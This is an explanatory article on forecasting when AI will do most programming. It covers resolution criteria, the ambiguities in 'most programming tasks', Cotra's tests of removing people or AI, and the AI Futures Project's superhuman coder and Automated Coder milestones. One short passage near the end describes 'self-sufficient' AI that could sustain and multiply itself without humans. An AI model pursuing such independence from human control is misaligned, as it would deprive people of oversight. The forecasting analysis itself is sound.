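# AI That Does Most Programming, Coding Assistance and AGI as Forecasting Targets

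## How a forecast is settled, and why programming is forecast

AI forecasting means putting dates or probabilities on what artificial intelligence will be able to do and what effects it will have. Programming has become one of its main subjects. Some software companies already get much of their code from AI, and forecasters look to programming for early signs of larger changes.

Predictions in this area concern three things that people easily run together. *Coding assistance* is AI that makes programmers faster while people still direct, check and complete the work. *A system capable of most programming* would do the bulk of that work itself, with no programmer standing by to finish it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a milestone of this kind, the Automated Coder, for AI that can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) reaches beyond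 software. It is roughly AI that can do almost all the mental work people can, though definitions differ: Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, mean by it systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. (Their review, for the research organisation RAND, is unusual in that language models drafted most of the text and the researchers then checked and revised it.)

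Coding assistance is an everyday product in 2026, so forecasts about it mostly concern how many programmers use it and how much faster it makes them. Forecasts about AGI, or about a system that does most programming, usually concern when it will arrive.

### Targets, criteria and medians

A *forecasting target* is the event or quantity whose date or value a forecast predicts, such as rain in Oslo on Friday or AI that does most programming. A rain gauge is enough to check the Oslo forecast, but there is no comparable instrument for programming, so forecasters attach *resolution criteria*, the written rules that decide whether a forecast came true. Writing these rules usually requires *operationalization*, restating a vague idea as something people can observe or measure. For example, "AI is good at programming" might become "an AI system scores at least 90% on a named test before a named date".

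On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, people enter and revise predictions until a question's closing date, and administrators later apply the question's criteria to what happened. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus asks question writers to define their terms, name a data source where they can, and say what happens if that source disappears. It strongly discourages changes to a question once it is open, because people have already forecast on the old wording. It also normally rejects questions that would take administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve. This limits what questions about AI programming can ask, since nobody can audit the world's software work in that time.

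Many AI forecasts reach the public as a single year, usually a median. A *median forecast* is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues review, AI researchers' median estimate gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. The other 50% is the chance that this happens later or never. Seeing such machines arrive in 2035, or finding that they still don't exist in 2048, would not prove the forecaster wrong.

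A median also doesn't show the spread around it. Two people may both give 2032 as their median for AI that does most programming but disagree about the near future, with one giving it a 5% chance by the end of 2027 and the other 30%.

### The clairvoyance test

Written criteria can still be too vague to settle a forecast. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a dish of cultured meat (animal tissue grown outside an animal) for less than $100. Near the end of 2021, it was quite unclear how the bet should be settled, because the wording didn't define "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant". An arbiter eventually had to define them.

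The clairvoyance test catches this sort of fault in advance. A question passes if someone who knew every future fact could answer it at once, without asking what it meant. The decision analyst Ronald Howard described the idea in 1988, in *Decision Analysis*, under the name "clarity test". His clairvoyant had access to all future newspapers and the readings of every instrument. In later teaching, Howard added that the clairvoyant has perfect knowledge but no judgment. Such a person could report how many code changes a company accepted in 2027 and who or what wrote each one, but not whether AI did "most of the real work", because that is a matter of opinion.

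Metaculus names the test after Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, and gives an AI example that does not clearly pass: whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply. A clairvoyant who knew everything about the system's behaviour still could not tell what counts as a goal. "Will AI do most programming by the end of 2027?" fails in the same way, because it does not specify what "most" refers to or how much human help is allowed.

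Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, described a trade-off between rigor and relevance in choosing questions to forecast. Questions that resolve with complete clarity tend to be about small things, while the questions policymakers care about are too loose for a forecasting tournament. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, note that earlier attempts to automate question writing relied on recurring data such as weather and stock prices, which limited how varied and useful the questions could be.

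A clear question can also mislead if it is about a convenient proxy for the ability that matters. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a Second Thoughts blog post from the period of OpenAI's GPT-4, gives the bar exam as an example. A pass is easy to verify, and GPT-4 passed without the memory and reliable extended reasoning that legal practice requires.

Tetlock's remedy was to ask a cluster of small questions that each bear a little on the large one. The political scientist Margaret Levi objected that the small events might not add up to the big one. Tetlock agreed that they might not, and said the answers would only make the big event more or less likely.

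### Capability, use and effect

Much confusion about dates also arises because people forecast different stages of the same development. Sarma and colleagues separate these stages. *Capability* means that a system able to do the thing exists somewhere, perhaps only inside the company that built it. *Use*, which they call operational deployment, means that people have built the capability into widely used products or ways of working. *Effect* means a measurable change in productivity, jobs, security or the balance between states. For coding assistance, the usual measure of effect is *speed-up*, which researchers also call uplift. It is programmers' output with AI divided by what they would produce in the same time without it.

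AI can gain a capability many years before that capability has wide effects. In an example from RAND, a computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030, an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, and both turn out to be right. "AI will do most programming by 2028" has the same ambiguity. It could mean that one laboratory has a model that can do most programming, or that most software companies use AI for most of theirs.

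It is unclear how long the gaps will last. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing. By contrast, software spreads over the internet almost at once, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues cite both cases and warn against assuming that the old gaps will hold for AI. The history of electrification is good evidence that a long delay is possible, but it is a poor basis for predicting how long the delay will be.

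The stages also don't always arrive in order. Second Thoughts predicts that replacing workers will lag behind AI's capability in many jobs because of regulation and ordinary friction, but that some employers will install AI before it is ready. Layoffs of programmers would therefore not be enough to show that AI can do their work.

### From completing lines to whole tasks

The first widely used AI coding tools completed code as a programmer typed. GitHub Copilot, released in 2021, suggested the rest of a line or a short function, which the programmer could accept or type over. Chatbots then let people ask for code in ordinary language. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, dates this stage at the company to 2023–2025, when staff used chatbots for short snippets and copied the output into their text editors. Second Thoughts judged that coding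 assistants of the GPT-4 period could handle many small jobs that might take a person a few minutes.

*Coding agents* came next. These are AI systems that take one instruction and work through many steps, planning the task, writing and editing code in a project's files, running tests and correcting errors. The work may end in a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes that others can review before it enters the project's shared codebase and becomes *merged code*. Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025, and by mid-2026 the company described agents that run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

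Researchers track this growth with the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Length is measured by how long the task would take a skilled person, and the model may need far less time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours at a 50% success rate. By June 2026 Anthropic was citing a METR figure of at least 16 hours for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, which is at the upper end of what METR's tasks can measure.

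Coding agents work less independently in ordinary use than one would expect from those numbers. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. A typical session had about four rounds of instruction and response. Claude took around ten actions per instruction on average, and occasionally more than a hundred. Only about 56% of sessions consisted of writing, fixing or testing code or directing other agents. In the rest, people ran and deployed software, explored or planned, analysed data or wrote documents.

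These are one company's figures for one product, and they depend on an AI model's reading of each session. They also leave out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity, so the most independent work is probably missing. Still, most of what the study describes is coding assistance under the definition above. An agent may write all the code in a session while a person decides what to build and whether it is finished.

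### Why forecasters watch programming

Programming is easier to check than most office work. Programmers routinely write tests, small programs that run a piece of code and check whether it gives the right result, and a computer can run the same tests on code written by an AI system. This makes it easy to build a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing AI systems. One well-known benchmark, SWE-bench, gives a model a real codebase and a real bug report, then checks whether the model's change fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests.

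A passing test is mainly evidence that code works, but Anthropic's engineers also want code that another engineer can understand and build on. The outcome of a forecast also depends on the scoring rule. In the Claude Code study, people in software occupations achieved at least partial success in 89% of the sessions that produced code. When Anthropic required full success and at least one hard sign of it, such as passing tests or committed work, the figure was 34%. A forecast that AI will "succeed" at most coding sessions would therefore be true under the looser rule but false under the stricter one.

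Programming is also forecast because companies that sell coding tools have a financial incentive to measure them and publish the results. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, the main site where developers host code, has more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Such reports give forecasters plenty of data, though some of it is selected to make the products look good.

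Programming is also part of AI research. Anthropic divides the building of a leading model into engineering, which includes writing the code and overseeing the training, and research, which includes choosing experiments and interpreting them. It gives each new Claude model the same exercise, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. People had set the goal and the measure of success in advance, and Anthropic says Claude still falls well short of people in choosing goals.

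Progress in coding may feed back into progress in AI, and some forecasters treat it as a warning sign. Sarma and colleagues propose that planners revise their longer-timeline assumptions once AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own. Their proposal treats programming as evidence about AI in general, but the step from automated coding to AGI needs a separate argument.

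## What "most programming tasks" can mean

Even complete knowledge of the future would not settle a forecast about "most programming tasks", because people can read each word differently. They might count finished tasks or hours of work, and they might call a task solved when the code passes its tests or only when nobody had to step in. An invented firm with round numbers illustrates how far apart the answers can be.

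### "Most" of what?

The firm has 100 programming tasks to do in a year. AI working alone completes most of the small ones and none of the large ones.

| Kind of task | Number | Hours each, for a skilled person | Total hours | Completed by AI alone | Hours those represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 70 | 1 | 70 | 63 | 63 |
| Features | 25 | 8 | 200 | 10 | 80 |
| Projects | 5 | 80 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
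| All | 100 | | 670 | 73 | 143 |

AI has solved 73% of the tasks, but these account for only 143 of the 670 hours, or 21%. The figures differ because the firm has many small tasks, while a few large ones take up most of the time. Better AI would not necessarily close the gap. If AI could do every fix and every feature, it would complete 95% of the tasks, but these would account for only 40% of the hours. To pass half of the hours, it would have to finish at least one project.

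Counting lines of code gives a third answer. Say that a fix takes 10 lines, a feature 300 and a project 4,000, which makes 28,200 lines in all. People lead the five projects and the 15 features that AI could not finish alone, but AI drafts 80% of the code in them. AI then writes 23,230 lines, or 82% of the total, most of them for those projects and features.

Predictions that AI will write 90% of code use this last unit, and so do many surveys. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), from the programming-tool company JetBrains, reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers about the code they had produced in the previous month. On average, they said that agents had written about 47% of it entirely. Around 22% of developers put the agents' share above 80%. JetBrains notes that these figures describe how people generate code, not software development as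 a whole.

Even when code is measured in lines, AI's share depends on which lines are counted. Anthropic attributes more than 80% of the lines merged into its production codebase to Claude, while its leaders have estimated 90% or more for a wider count that includes scripts and experimental code. The share also depends on whether discarded code counts. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of real sessions with coding agents, only about 60% of the agents' code ended up in users' commits, the changes that programmers save to a project's history. If an agent writes 1,000 lines and a person writes 400, the agent has written 71% of the code. If 600 of the agent's lines and all of the person's are kept, the agent's share of the finished code is 60%.

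Value is probably the unit employers care about most, and it is the hardest to count. In a survey of AI use among technical workers, METR (2026) separated speed from value, which it defined as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". In the invented firm, one of the seven fixes AI missed might be for a fault that stops customers from paying. The firm might also scrap two of its large projects. Either would change AI's share of the value without changing the number of tasks AI completed.

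"Most" also needs a threshold. At 51%, the invented firm passes on tasks and lines but fails on hours, and at 90% it fails on all three. High thresholds are especially sensitive to wording. When the AI Futures Project defined AGI by performance on "virtually all" cognitive tasks, a reader compared this to predicting when a spaceship will go "almost" at the speed of light, where 99% is much harder to reach than 98%. Similarly, the last 5% of the invented firm's tasks contain 60% of its hours. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* avoids choosing a percentage by requiring a superhuman coder to do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, which is much more demanding than "most".

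All of these percentages assume an agreed definition of a task. There is no standard economic way to divide work into tasks, as METR (2026) noted in an article on how AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose a manager in the firm splits each project into 80 one-hour assignments, and AI can complete 60 of every 80. AI's share of the tasks rises only from 73% to 75%, but its share of the hours rises from 21% to 66%. The increase comes from a person's planning, which turned work the AI could not do into work it could, and not from any improvement in the AI. The calculation leaves out the time that person spent planning.

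Forecasters can also disagree about how to count time on work that many people do in parallel. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimated the length of the tasks that an AI must complete at an 80% success rate to count as an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median was one year of human work and Lifland's was 125 years. Lifland attributed the difference partly to how much reliability each of them required and partly to how they counted time on shared tasks.

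### What counts as programming

In its narrowest sense, programming is writing code to someone else's specification, but professional programmers do much more. Anthropic describes how its engineers' assignments change with experience. A new engineer might be asked to fix a broken export button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the approach. The most senior engineers decide which problems are worth working on.

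Some programming work involves writing very little code. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure flag responsible, then confirmed a fix. According to the company, this took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Most programmers would consider this kind of debugging part of their job, but a definition limited to writing code to a specification would exclude it.

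Surveys of working time indicate how much the definition matters. For *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked 484 Microsoft developers how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities in the previous week. Communication and meetings typically took about 12% of the week, coding new features 11%, debugging 9%, designing systems 6% and reviewing other people's code 5%. The rest went to activities such as testing, documentation, security requirements and customer support.

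On those figures, an AI system that wrote all the code for new features and did nothing else would take over about a ninth of the working week. Coding takes only about a third of the time spent on coding, debugging, design and review combined. The numbers are rough because they are self-reported by developers at one company, only 8% of those invited completed the survey, and a security campaign was under way at the time. The survey was also run in June and July 2024, before coding agents were common, so writing code by hand may well take a smaller share of the week now.

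Other surveys suggest that Microsoft was not unusual. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) compares several and puts active coding at about 11–16% of working time when researchers break the week into fine categories. The share rises above 60% when they define coding broadly to include related activities such as debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). "AI will do most programming" could therefore refer to less than a sixth of the job or to well over half of it.

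The definition also matters for the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied, where people did most of the planning and Claude did most of the execution. Claude did most of the programming in those sessions if programming means execution, but not if it includes deciding what to build and when the work is finished.

The split varies. In sessions where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per instruction, compared with about eight where people made more than 80% of the execution decisions. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%. The share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled, to about 20%. A definition based on what people do with coding tools would soon include a lot of work that few people would have called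 programming in 2021.

In Anthropic's (2025) study of its own staff, engineers said they kept high-level thinking for themselves, along with design decisions that depend on taste or knowledge of the organisation. Many expected that boundary to keep moving. Code review is harder to place. It took up only 5% of the week in the Microsoft survey, but Anthropic reports that human review became a bottleneck once AI began producing more code. A task that took little time in an older survey can therefore come to limit how fast the rest of the work gets done.

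How broadly "programming" is defined probably matters more than any other choice in interpreting the phrase. By mid-2026, the narrow reading had already come true at some companies, so a forecast of it for 2027 would mostly describe the present. The broad reading also requires AI to take over planning and design, which people still mostly do.

### When is a task solved?

An AI system that "solves 60% of tasks" might solve six tasks in ten every time and the other four never, or it might solve any given task on 60% of its attempts. In the first case, a manager at the invented firm who knows which tasks it can solve can hand those over without checking the results. In the second, she has to check everything. This is why published time horizons come with a success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

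Someone also has to decide whether an attempt succeeded. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of about 200 developers on how they review code from agents. To do so, 63% compared the code with the requirements, 56% inspected the changes, and only 38% relied on automated tests. About half found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce. Some of the work that people accept as solved is therefore likely to contain unnoticed faults.

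AI can also judge whether a task succeeded. Anthropic puts Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks at 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another instance of Claude judged the sessions and counted one as successful only if Claude had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections. This sets a strict limit on human help, but it doesn't measure how the code performed once people started using it.

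Tasks that are easy to judge also tend to be the ones AI does best. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, covers large software engineering (SWE) jobs that need few new ideas and have results that are easy to check. It forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed about half the time on fairly difficult jobs of this kind that would take a person years. METR likewise reports that agents can now complete some projects lasting days to weeks, citing tests in which agents reproduced existing software.

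The pattern at the invented firm, where AI does the short tasks and fails at the long ones, therefore need not hold elsewhere. Suppose the firm's five projects were rewrites of old programs that already had thorough tests. AI might finish all five and still fail at a one-hour fix because nobody had written down what the program was supposed to do. The share of tasks that AI solves depends heavily on how many of each kind the sample contains.

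Human help is just as hard to define. In the Claude Code study, Anthropic rated how well each person seemed to understand the task. After adjusting for differences such as the kind and estimated value of the work, 15% of sessions with novices met the strictest measure of success, compared with 28–33% of sessions with people of intermediate or greater expertise. Part of the success evidently came from the person giving the instructions. A forecast that AI will solve most tasks should specify whether an expert may write those instructions and whether anyone may correct the AI during the task.

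How much help people allow varies a lot in practice. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who on average used Claude in 59% of their work. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to it. Anthropic acknowledges that some may have taken "fully" to mean no checking at all and others to allow a quick look. The models have improved considerably since then, so the 20% is out of date, but a new survey would have the same ambiguity.

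Cost needs a limit too. In an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, Claude agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. That may be a good price for a research result, but it is far too much for repairing an export button. People's time also needs to be counted, and it is easy to miss. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' use of coding agents, some respondents found that checking the output sometimes took more time than the agent had saved. Respondents' estimates of the hours their tools saved them also left out the time they spent dealing with colleagues' AI-generated material.

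Most of these points can be settled in advance. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a writer at the research organisation tested AI on three tasks from their own work. A task counted as completed only if the writer would want to use the result. AI had to work alone, except that it received two rounds of comments on the article it drafted. One task was to rebuild the website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. In February 2026 Claude Code produced a website that ran but gave badly wrong predictions, so it failed the writer's test, although it would have passed a test of whether the site worked.

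### Yesterday's tasks and today's

A forecaster also has to choose between the tasks programmers did before AI could help and the tasks they do now. METR calls these "old tasks" and "new tasks", and gives an example of how they differ.

An engineer works eight hours a day, spending half the time writing documents and half making code changes. Each document or code change takes an hour, so the engineer produces four of each. AI then halves the time for a code change but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and now produces four documents and eight code changes.

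With AI, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, a speed-up of 8/6, or 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a speed-up of 12/8, or 50%. Under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two. The 33% figure leaves out the benefit of switching to work that has become faster, while the 50% figure counts all the extra code changes as though the engineer would have wanted them even if each took as long as before. METR illustrates this with a formula in which value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes. Value then rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7, or by about 41%.

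The gap widens as AI gets better. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, the same formulas give gains of 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick, which can show an enormous speed-up but have little value.

The share of tasks that AI solves can change in the same way. Suppose the invented firm orders 300 small fixes the next year instead of 70 because they now cost almost nothing. AI still completes nine in ten of them. Its share of all tasks rises from 73% to 85%, and its share of the hours from 21% to 39%, even though the AI is no more capable than before.

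There is good evidence that people work on different things when code takes less effort to produce. The Anthropic staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude, or roughly 16% of all their work, would not have happened otherwise. Examples included dashboards, extra documentation and small repairs that nobody had found time for. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, engineers also described much of their use of agents as exploration, work in unfamiliar code, or tasks they would otherwise have put off.

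Some of this work is substantial. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The company would probably never have assigned anyone to the job, so it would not appear on the old list, but its four years would dominate a count of hours on the new one.

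The opposite happens when the list covers only what people still do. In the firm's original year, people were left with seven fixes, 15 features and five projects, all of which AI had failed to complete. The programmers would answer "none" if asked what share of their own tasks AI could do alone. That answer might hardly change even if AI kept taking over work for years, because each task would leave the list once AI could do it. Epoch AI expects something similar in its own jobs, with people moving to whatever AI still does badly. It warns that equating a job with one activity and forecasting when AI can do that activity will probably make the job seem closer to automation than it is.

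The list of tasks changed during one experiment. In a study that began in August 2025, METR (2026) asked experienced open-source developers to submit tasks from their own projects, then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The experiment therefore left out many of the tasks on which AI probably helped most. METR is considering a simpler design in which everyone receives a fixed task.

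A fixed list of tasks is better for forecasting what AI can do because the tasks stay the same from year to year. However, the list will become outdated, and AI could eventually complete nearly all of a 2021 programmer's work while programmers stay busy with other tasks. A changing list is a better measure of whether companies still need programmers, but it is a poor target for a forecast with a specific date because nobody knows in advance what will be on it.

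### The case for the loose phrase

The phrase "most programming tasks" is useful even though it can be defined in many ways. With it, a speaker can quickly say that they expect AI to take over the bulk of the work and not just speed it up. A full list of conditions would take a page, and few people would read it. The short version can be enough for someone choosing a career or planning a company.

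A loose phrase also avoids tying the forecast to a poor proxy for what it is meant to predict. Epoch AI's example is GDPval, a set of realistic job tasks that OpenAI assembled at great expense with the help of hundreds of experts. AI models matched industry experts on it soon after its release, but the economic effects of AI remained muted. If a forecaster had defined job automation as parity on GDPval, their forecast would have counted as correct even though the automation they had in mind hadn't happened. Epoch AI argues for giving up some rigour to get closer to real work, by having people judge AI on tasks they actually do.

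More carefully defined milestones also have problems. A reader objected that the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder milestone was ambiguous, and suggested that whether AI had reached it would be clear only once AI was well past it. One of the forecasters accepted the weaknesses and asked for a better idea, because the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse. "Most programming tasks" is unclear in the same way. If AI did 2% of the work by every measure, or 98%, the choice of unit wouldn't affect the answer.

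The phrase is ambiguous in intermediate cases, and programming in 2026 is one of them. Someone who predicted that AI would be doing most programming by now could cite the code merged at Anthropic and claim to be right, while a critic could cite the 47% average in the JetBrains survey and say it hasn't happened yet.

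## Helping programmers and replacing them

AI can account for most of a company's output even though the company would produce nothing without its programmers. Ajeya Cotra, who published a 2020 report forecasting when AI might match the Industrial Revolution in its effects, explained why in a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. People can test how much a field depends on machines by removing the machines and seeing how far output falls. Removing the people instead can produce a very different result.

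Cotra's example is farming. If farmers had to give up their tractors, weeders and tillers and work like medieval peasants, she expects yields would fall by well over 90%. If nobody did any farm work, yields would fall by 100%, because ploughs and combine harvesters don't plant and harvest on their own. Farmers have far more machinery than they did in the year 1000, but removing the people would cause the same loss as it would have then. According to Cotra, that loss has always been 100% in every major sector of the economy.

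The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines are complements, meaning that each makes the other more productive. If a team would lose 60% of its output without AI, it doesn't follow that the programmers contribute only the other 40%, because the team might lose all its output without them.

### People alone, AI alone and both together

These tests compare three quantities: a group's monthly output when people work alone (H), when AI works alone (A), and when both work together (B). Removing the people takes output from B to A, a loss of (B − A)/B. Removing the AI takes it from B to H, a loss of (B − H)/B. The speed-up from AI is B/H, which does not depend on A.

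Cotra defines three milestones by the effect of removing people from a field. *Adequacy* is the first time that removing all the people would slow the field by less than 100%, so that machines can make some progress alone, however slowly. *Parity* is the first time that removing the AIs would slow the field more than removing all the people. Both slowdowns are measured from B, so parity means that A is greater than H. *Supremacy* is the first time that removing the people would increase output. Chess has reached this point. A person paired with a chess program can still draw against another program by accepting every move their own program suggests, but including the person adds expense without improving play.

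Cotra also sets a threshold for "full automation" of AI research and development (R&D), which is met if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She calls the 25% arbitrary and says a forecaster could choose a larger or smaller number.

Suppose that a team's people could produce 100 units alone, its AI could produce 120 alone, and together they produce 250.

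| Test | Condition | When H = 100, A = 120, B = 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | A > 0 | Passed |
| Parity | A > H | Passed, since 120 is more than 100 |
| Cotra's full-automation rule | A > 0.75B | Failed, since 120 is less than 187.5 |
| Supremacy | A > B | Failed, since 120 is less than 250 |

The team would lose 60% of its output without the AI and 52% without the programmers. It would be fair to say that AI now matters more to the team than its programmers do, but dismissing them would still eliminate more than half of the team's output. Cotra expects this sort of mixture at parity, with people still better than AI at many important subtasks.

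She describes her full-automation rule as somewhat beyond parity, but how far beyond depends on the speed-up. At parity, when A equals H, removing the people loses a fraction 1 − H/B of the output, where B/H is the speed-up. A team would lose half its output at a speed-up of 2 and 95% at a speed-up of 20. Parity is therefore weaker evidence that an employer can do without its programmers when AI assistance speeds them up more.

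With a speed-up below 4/3, the order can reverse. If people alone produce 90, AI alone 80 and both together 100, removing the people lowers output by 20% and removing the AI lowers it by 10%. The team passes Cotra's rule without reaching parity. This could happen if AI and people were good at the same things, so that either could do most of the work alone and adding the other would help little.

### Large speed-ups without independence

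AI can speed up work enormously even if it can produce nothing alone. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses Amdahl's law, in which the speed-up is 1/(1 − f) and f is the fraction of tasks that AI has automated. The formula applies when the automated tasks take almost no time, so people can spend all their hours on the rest. If AI has automated 90% of the work, people can put ten times as much effort into the remaining 10%, and everything gets done ten times as fast. At 95% the speed-up is 20 times, and at 99% it is 100 times.

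In the model, more of one task also can't make up for the absence of another. If AI had automated 99% of the tasks, B would be 100 times H, but A would be 0, because the last 1% would go undone without people. Real programming is less rigid, since a team that stopped writing documentation would still produce software, though it would be worse. The note also took only about 15 hours to produce. Still, its formula clearly illustrates why evidence about B/H is weak evidence about A.

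The same problem came up in August 2026, when the AI Futures Project began using coding speed-up to forecast its Automated Coder. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate was that the speed-up would be about 20x when the milestone arrived, and the group's full model gave 32x. A reader replied that any multiple of zero is zero, so if a company has no coders left, it doesn't matter how much faster AI would have made them. The reader asked whether evidence that AI works independently of coders should count for much more than evidence about speed-ups.

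The forecasters connect the two with an assumption. In their model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve whose upper limit is above 100%, so at some point no task requires a person, and a rising speed-up shows how close that point is. They chose the higher limit because they think it unrealistic that people would always be better at some important coding tasks. That seems reasonable in the long run, but if AI remained unable to do a few tasks for several years, the speed-up could pass 20 while AI still couldn't do the work on its own.

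These estimates also show that parity and Cotra's rule could be far apart in coding. If AI alone produced as much as people alone, and the two together produced 20 times as much as the people alone, removing the people would cut coding output by 95%. To keep the loss under 25%, AI alone would have to produce more than 15 times as much as the people alone.

### Coding is one part of AI research

Cotra applies her tests to AI research as a whole, of which coding is only one part. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats coding separately from *research taste*, the ability to set research directions, choose experiments and learn from their results. If a company's AI could write all the code but could not tell a promising experiment from a useless one, the company might manage without its coders, but progress would stop if its researchers left as well. AI would then have reached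 parity in coding without reaching even adequacy in AI research.

Cotra's full-automation rule is therefore closer to a later milestone in the AI Futures Model, the Superhuman AI Researcher. This AI can do all of a company's AI research, with research taste matching the best human researcher's. One forecaster's date for "automating AI research" may be years away from another's date for "automating coding" even if they agree on all the facts.

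Research also needs computing power for experiments, which changes how a loss of labour affects progress. METR's note models research progress with a Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies a power of labour by a power of computing. If the two count equally, progress depends on the square root of each. In the earlier example, removing the people cuts productive labour to 120/250, or 48%, of its former level. Progress falls only to √0.48, or about 69%, and this 31% slowdown is not far from passing Cotra's rule. The rule is easier to pass when applied to research progress, as Cotra's is, than when applied to the amount of code or other work.

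Other targets imagine removing an even larger group of people. Cotra also applies adequacy, parity and supremacy to AI production, by which she means the chips, factories, power plants and other industries that AI systems need. In the Asterisk interview *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she describes an extreme version, "self-sufficient" AI. If a plague killed everyone, such AI systems could repair themselves and keep increasing their numbers with the factories, mines and robots they already had. An AI that could replace every programmer might still fail this test if it needed people to restore its power after an outage.

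### The superhuman coder

The two best-known coding milestones come from Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues. The older one is the *superhuman coder* (SC) in AI 2027's timelines forecast of April 2025. An AI system counts as an SC if it meets the following conditions at the company that has it:

- With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers.
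- On average, each agent completes the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.
- The agents can do such tasks in any human researcher's area of expertise.

The speed refers to how quickly the agents finish tasks, so they don't have to write or "think" 30 times as fast as a person if they can save time in other ways. At a company with 200 research engineers, 5% of the computing budget would have to support 6,000 agents, each of which could finish a task in 16 minutes that takes the best engineer eight hours.

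The definition of a superhuman coder (SC) covers implementing experiments but not thinking of them or setting priorities, which people still do. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic guessed that the first SC would have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading AI company, but they did not require this.

Even when people set the priorities, the AI has a lot to decide. Dan Schwarz, whose group FutureSearch contributed to the AI 2027 forecast, gives the example of a request to speed up one piece of code. Agents would have to choose an approach, divide the work among themselves and combine the results. AI 2027 sets out several steps between doing well on a benchmark of AI research tasks and becoming a superhuman coder (SC). The AI must handle changes of more than 20,000 lines in codebases of more than 500,000. It must then work without ready-made tests, from a vague description of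 what the project should deliver, and after that run several connected projects at once. FutureSearch disagreed most with the other forecasters about working without tests or other feedback, which it expected AI to take much longer to learn.

In *AI Futures Model*, the AI Futures Project later restated the SC as a single productivity requirement. The AI working alone must be as productive as a company whose coders were all as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies each. This is a removal test, because the AI has to reach that level without any human coders, and the level is far beyond parity. In the group's model, multiplying the number of coders by some factor is worth roughly as much as multiplying their speed by the square root of that factor, because 30 people can't finish a project 30 times as fast as one person. Thirty copies therefore count for about 5.5 times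 the speed, and the requirement is equivalent to coders as good as the company's best working about 160 times as fast.

### Three wordings of the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project now uses the *Automated Coder* (AC) as its main coding milestone. An AC does not have to be 30 times as fast or 30 times as numerous as human programmers. Lifland has described the superhuman coder (SC) as similar but somewhat stronger. The difference in output is large, but the two could arrive close together if AI were improving quickly enough.

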